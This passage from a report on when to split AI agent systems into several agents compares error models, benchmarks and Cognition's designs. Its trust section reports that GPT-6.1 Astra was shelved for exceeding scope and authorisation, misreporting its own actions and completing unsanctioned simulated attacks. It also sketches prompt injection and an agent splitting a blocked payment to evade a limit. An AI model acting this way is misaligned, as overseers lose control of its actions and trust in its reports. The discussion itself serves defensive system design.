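In the model by Anchan and Sen, a stronger base model would have a lower λ, the growth in error per token of context. Halving λ in their ledger example, with everything else unchanged, gives

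2 × (0.02 + 0.00075) / 0.001 = 41.5,

so the crossover depth moves from 22 steps to 42. A single agent would now be the better choice for a 30-step task that previously favoured a new agent at every step.

But a stronger model may also write better handoff notes. If the handoff loss h halves as well, the crossover returns to 22 steps, because it depends mainly on the ratio of h to λ. There is some reason to expect h to fall, since Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (April 2026) that models had become much better at condensing information for a collaborator.

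People also give stronger models longer tasks. Yan's company, Cognition, is now working on agents that can handle a product feature spread over ten separate code changes, or a week of work instead of an afternoon. When a single agent keeps its whole history, the loss from its growing context is roughly ½λkL². Doubling the number of steps L therefore roughly quadruples the loss, and if λ is halved at the same time, the loss still about doubles.

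These are the success rates in the ledger example when λ falls and the task doubles in length:

| Error growth per token (λ) | Steps | Single agent | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 51.7% | 68.0% |
| Halved | 22 | 70.3% | 77.5% |
| Halved | 44 | 30.5% | 59.6% |
| Quartered | 44 | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On the 22-step task, halving λ reduces the split system's lead from 16 points to 7. If the task then doubles in length, the lead grows to 29 points. λ has to fall to a quarter of its original value for the longer task to resemble the original one.

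*OrchBench* (2026), which simulates how multi-agent plans would run, found a similar pattern. When the simulated context limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, the average advantage of several agents on its quality measure fell from 0.302 to 0.007. At the higher limit, a single agent did better on problems with 50 subtasks or fewer, but several agents still led by 0.362 on the largest problems, which had 100 subtasks. The single agent had to compress its history 240 times on average to finish those.

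It is uncertain whether stronger models will make splitting less useful in practice. They strengthen the case for a single agent on tasks of a fixed length, but a company that keeps giving its agents longer tasks may find splitting just as useful as before. Anchan and Sen measured λ and h for only one model, so their results don't show which of the two falls faster.

### Some models are too weak to manage specialists

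Some evidence from 2026 suggests that splitting helps stronger models more, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can divide up work, write clear instructions and combine the results. This conflicts with the counterargument, which assumes that splitting helps weak models most.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, had six models learn to predict which drugs Ugandan doctors would prescribe to children with epilepsy. Each model learned from the records of 50 patients. In one version, the model wrote a list of rules for itself, and in the other it wrote instructions for specialist agents that each looked for one clinical signal in the notes. A prediction counted as correct if any of three suggested drug combinations matched the doctor's choice.

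This table gives the average difference between the two versions, over two groups of patients and three visits:

| Model | Specialists compared with rules |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.9 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | −7.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.5 |

The two smallest models did worse with specialists. Rajesh and colleagues found that small models often struggled to create useful specialists or write them clear instructions. The larger models all improved on average, but the gains were small and didn't rise steadily with size. Qwen3-32B's results ranged from a gain of 12.9 points on one set of visits to a loss of 9.6 on another.

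The researchers also tested a team of specialist agents they had designed from neurologists' comments. The separate agents scored 5 to 8 points higher than one prompt containing all the same roles. Some of that improvement may have come from the team's extra model calls, which included a final safety review. All these scores measure agreement with the doctor, who may not have chosen the best treatment.

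*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) makes the stronger claim that teams of agents amplify a model's ability instead of making up for its absence. The models had to guess password-like strings by combining facts from different parts of invented documents. A team of three agents raised LLaMA-3 8B's success rate from 33.3% to 80.0%, but the paper reports no benefit for the weaker models.

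The data are too limited to support this claim. Each score comes from 15 trials. DeepSeek-V2, one of the supposedly weak models, rose from 0% with a single agent to 26.7% with a team, a larger gain than Mixtral, one of the capable models, made in rising from 40.0% to 53.3%. The published significance values appear to compare the teams with a simple pattern-matching program. Applying the same test to the teams and the single agents gives a p-value of about 0.03 for LLaMA-3 8B but 0.7 for Mixtral, so Mixtral's gain could easily be due to chance. The teams could also refine their guesses over three rounds.

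Better evidence comes from the hand-built split of investment questions by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which helped GPT-5 far more than GPT-4o.

### Does the benefit rise and then fall?

Together, these findings suggest a curve. A very weak model can't manage a team, a stronger one benefits from it, and a stronger one still doesn't need it. Sourati and colleagues provide the best test of this idea because their seven models include some of the strongest available. They compared a single agent with a planner, a set of specialists and a verifier, and found that the models fell into three groups by how they behaved when working alone:

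| Models | Behaviour as a single agent | Change in accuracy with a team | Cost of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Look at the data but often give up | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Often answer without looking | +22.8 | 4.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Look at the data and persist | −5.0 | 1.7 times |

The average gain from using a team rises and then falls as base models get stronger, but ability doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21% and 25% as single agents, yet a team added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini. Working alone, GPT-5.5 had answered 54% of the questions without using any tool. The team corrected this because the planner asked the specialists for evidence and they had to return some. Making the single agent use a tool first, or spend as many calls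 as the team, closed at most 37% of the gap between them.

The strongest models lost accuracy for a different reason. They were already careful, and the verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers and sometimes rejected good evidence. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra correctly determined in four calls whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In the team, the verifier wouldn't accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a source for fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that the question couldn't be answered.

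The benefit of splitting a system plausibly rises and then falls as base models get stronger, but where it peaks probably depends on the task. GPT-5 was one of the strongest models of its time, yet it gained a great deal from a split when the questions contained long tables. On an easy task, the same model might be past the peak. Before splitting a system, a company should find out what its single agent does wrong, because a team of agents can correct only some kinds of failure.

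Size isn't a reliable guide to capability either. In *OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that help run buildings, a medium-sized model chose the right tool 44.2% of the time on multi-agent tasks, compared with 57.5% for a smaller one. When computing resources were limited, giving the orchestrator the most capable model helped most, which agrees with the results of Żywot and colleagues.

### What Cognition uses now

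Yan's April 2026 post partly reverses the advice he gave in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* ten months earlier. He still rejects large groups of agents that make changes in parallel, because their decisions conflict. But Cognition now uses several designs in which other agents contribute ideas while changes stay "single-threaded", meaning they go through one agent at a time.

In one design, a second agent reviews code written by Devin, the company's coding agent. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it hasn't seen any of Devin's context. Devin may have spent hours on the task and filled its context, while the reviewer starts fresh and can question assumptions that Devin accepted. Devin, which knows more about what the user wants, then decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

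This reason for splitting could still apply as models improve, since even a strong model may benefit from a review that starts without the history. But Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, or for how many reported bugs were false alarms. He is also describing a product that Cognition sells.

Another design lets a cheap model consult an expensive one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". Cognition tried this with its own fast model, SWE-1.5, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. It saved time and money, but this split also required a fairly capable model, and SWE-1.5 was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. The design worked better with two frontier models, because each could pass on the subtasks that the other did better.

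Stronger models may also lead to more splitting because of cost. Yan expects the best models to become too expensive, and perhaps too slow, for most everyday tasks. A company might then use an expensive model for disputed amounts and a cheap one for routine invoices, which cheap models could not have handled a few years ago.

### Ability and trust

Reasons for splitting don't all depend on how well a model performs. Companies often require two people to approve a large payment even when both are excellent accountants, because either might be dishonest or might be deceived. A better accountant doesn't make the second approval unnecessary. The same applies to agents:

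| Reason to split | Depends on | Likely effect of a more able model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each context short | Ability | Weaker, unless tasks get longer |
| Give each agent fewer tools to choose from | Ability | Weaker |
| Limit what a hijacked agent can do | Trust | Little change unless it also resists attacks better |
| Have a separate component approve payments | Trust | Little change unless it also keeps to its instructions |
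| Use cheap models for routine work | Price | Possibly stronger |

A model that reliably resisted prompt injection and stayed within its instructions would weaken the trust-based reasons for splitting a system into components. Resistance to injection has improved, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

A perfect score in a test still leaves some risk. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is about 0.3% for 949 trials. At that rate, an attacker who sent the invoice company 300 hostile invoices would have roughly a 60% chance of at least one success. The payment limits burden the company so little that they are worth keeping even if the true rate is much lower.

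An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. In some tests, it continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

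Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also didn't always accurately report what it had done. That makes it more important to record actions at the tool call, where the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

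Part of the problem may be that users want agents to persist with difficult tasks but also to stay within their permissions, and these aims can conflict. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less inclined to stop when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. At the invoice company, a persistent agent might usefully find another way to read a damaged PDF, but it might also respond to a blocked payment by splitting the amount into two smaller ones. A prompt that forbids this may not be enough, so the payment system should enforce the limit itself.

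Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute raise similar concerns about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for instance because it considered the action harmless.

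These figures reflect both willingness and ability, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. So the increase doesn't prove that newer models are more willing to break rules. The figures are still useful for setting permissions, because a model that completes more of the harmful actions it attempts needs tighter limits even if it attempts them no more often.

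The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is one case, and OpenAI may correct the fault. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. But the case shows that a more able model is not always more trustworthy. Before a company removes a split because its new model no longer needs help with long contexts, it should check whether the split also limits permissions.

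### When the model creates its own subagents

Stronger models can also design the split themselves. Cognition's manager version of Devin breaks up a large task, starts other Devins to work on the parts, and coordinates them while they run. Yan says getting this to work coherently took a lot of effort. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrongly assumed that the agents they started could see the same information. Agents also didn't normally pass on discoveries that were useful to the others.

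His post doesn't say how Cognition sets these agents' permissions. The invoice company could decide in advance that its matcher may query orders and draft ledger entries. It can't do this for a subagent that an orchestrator creates while processing an unusual invoice, such as a "freight-charge investigator". The name doesn't determine whether this subagent should be able to read contracts, email the haulier or change the ledger.

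A reasonable rule is to give the subagent only permissions that its parent has and that its task requires:

A(subagent) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ P(task),

where P(task) is the set of permissions the task needs. The first part is easy for software to check. The second requires a trusted service outside the orchestrator to judge the task, and none of the versions that Noyan tested did this well enough to meet his own standard. If the orchestrator writes the task description, it can also influence the answer. An orchestrator that had read a hostile email might describe a payment to the attacker as "settling an overdue freight charge", and the service might reasonably conclude that the task required payment.

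The rule also makes the orchestrator as powerful as a single general agent. Subagents can receive only permissions that their parent already has, so the orchestrator must start with every permission that any of them might need. The company could instead let the orchestrator request permissions for its subagents without being able to use those permissions itself. That would prevent some accidents, but a hijacked orchestrator could still act through its subagents.

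Limits attached to tools and data apply to any agent that makes the call, so a company doesn't have to predict which subagents will exist. For example, a payment system can accept only amounts that match an order and only accounts in the supplier register.

Changing roles also make debugging harder. If the orchestrator creates a slightly different freight-charge investigator each time, the company can't count how often the investigator fails and has no stable component to test or replace. Engineers would have to group subagents by the kind of task they did, or test how the orchestrator creates them.

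The epilepsy system is a compromise. A model creates, edits and removes the specialists, but only while it is learning from past cases. It normally needs supporting evidence from more than one visit before it adds or changes a specialist, and the target is no more than five specialists. The invoice company could let a model propose specialists based on last year's invoices, then have an engineer review them and assign permissions before they handle real payments. The company would have fixed roles again, but no specialist ready for an invoice unlike any in last year's records.
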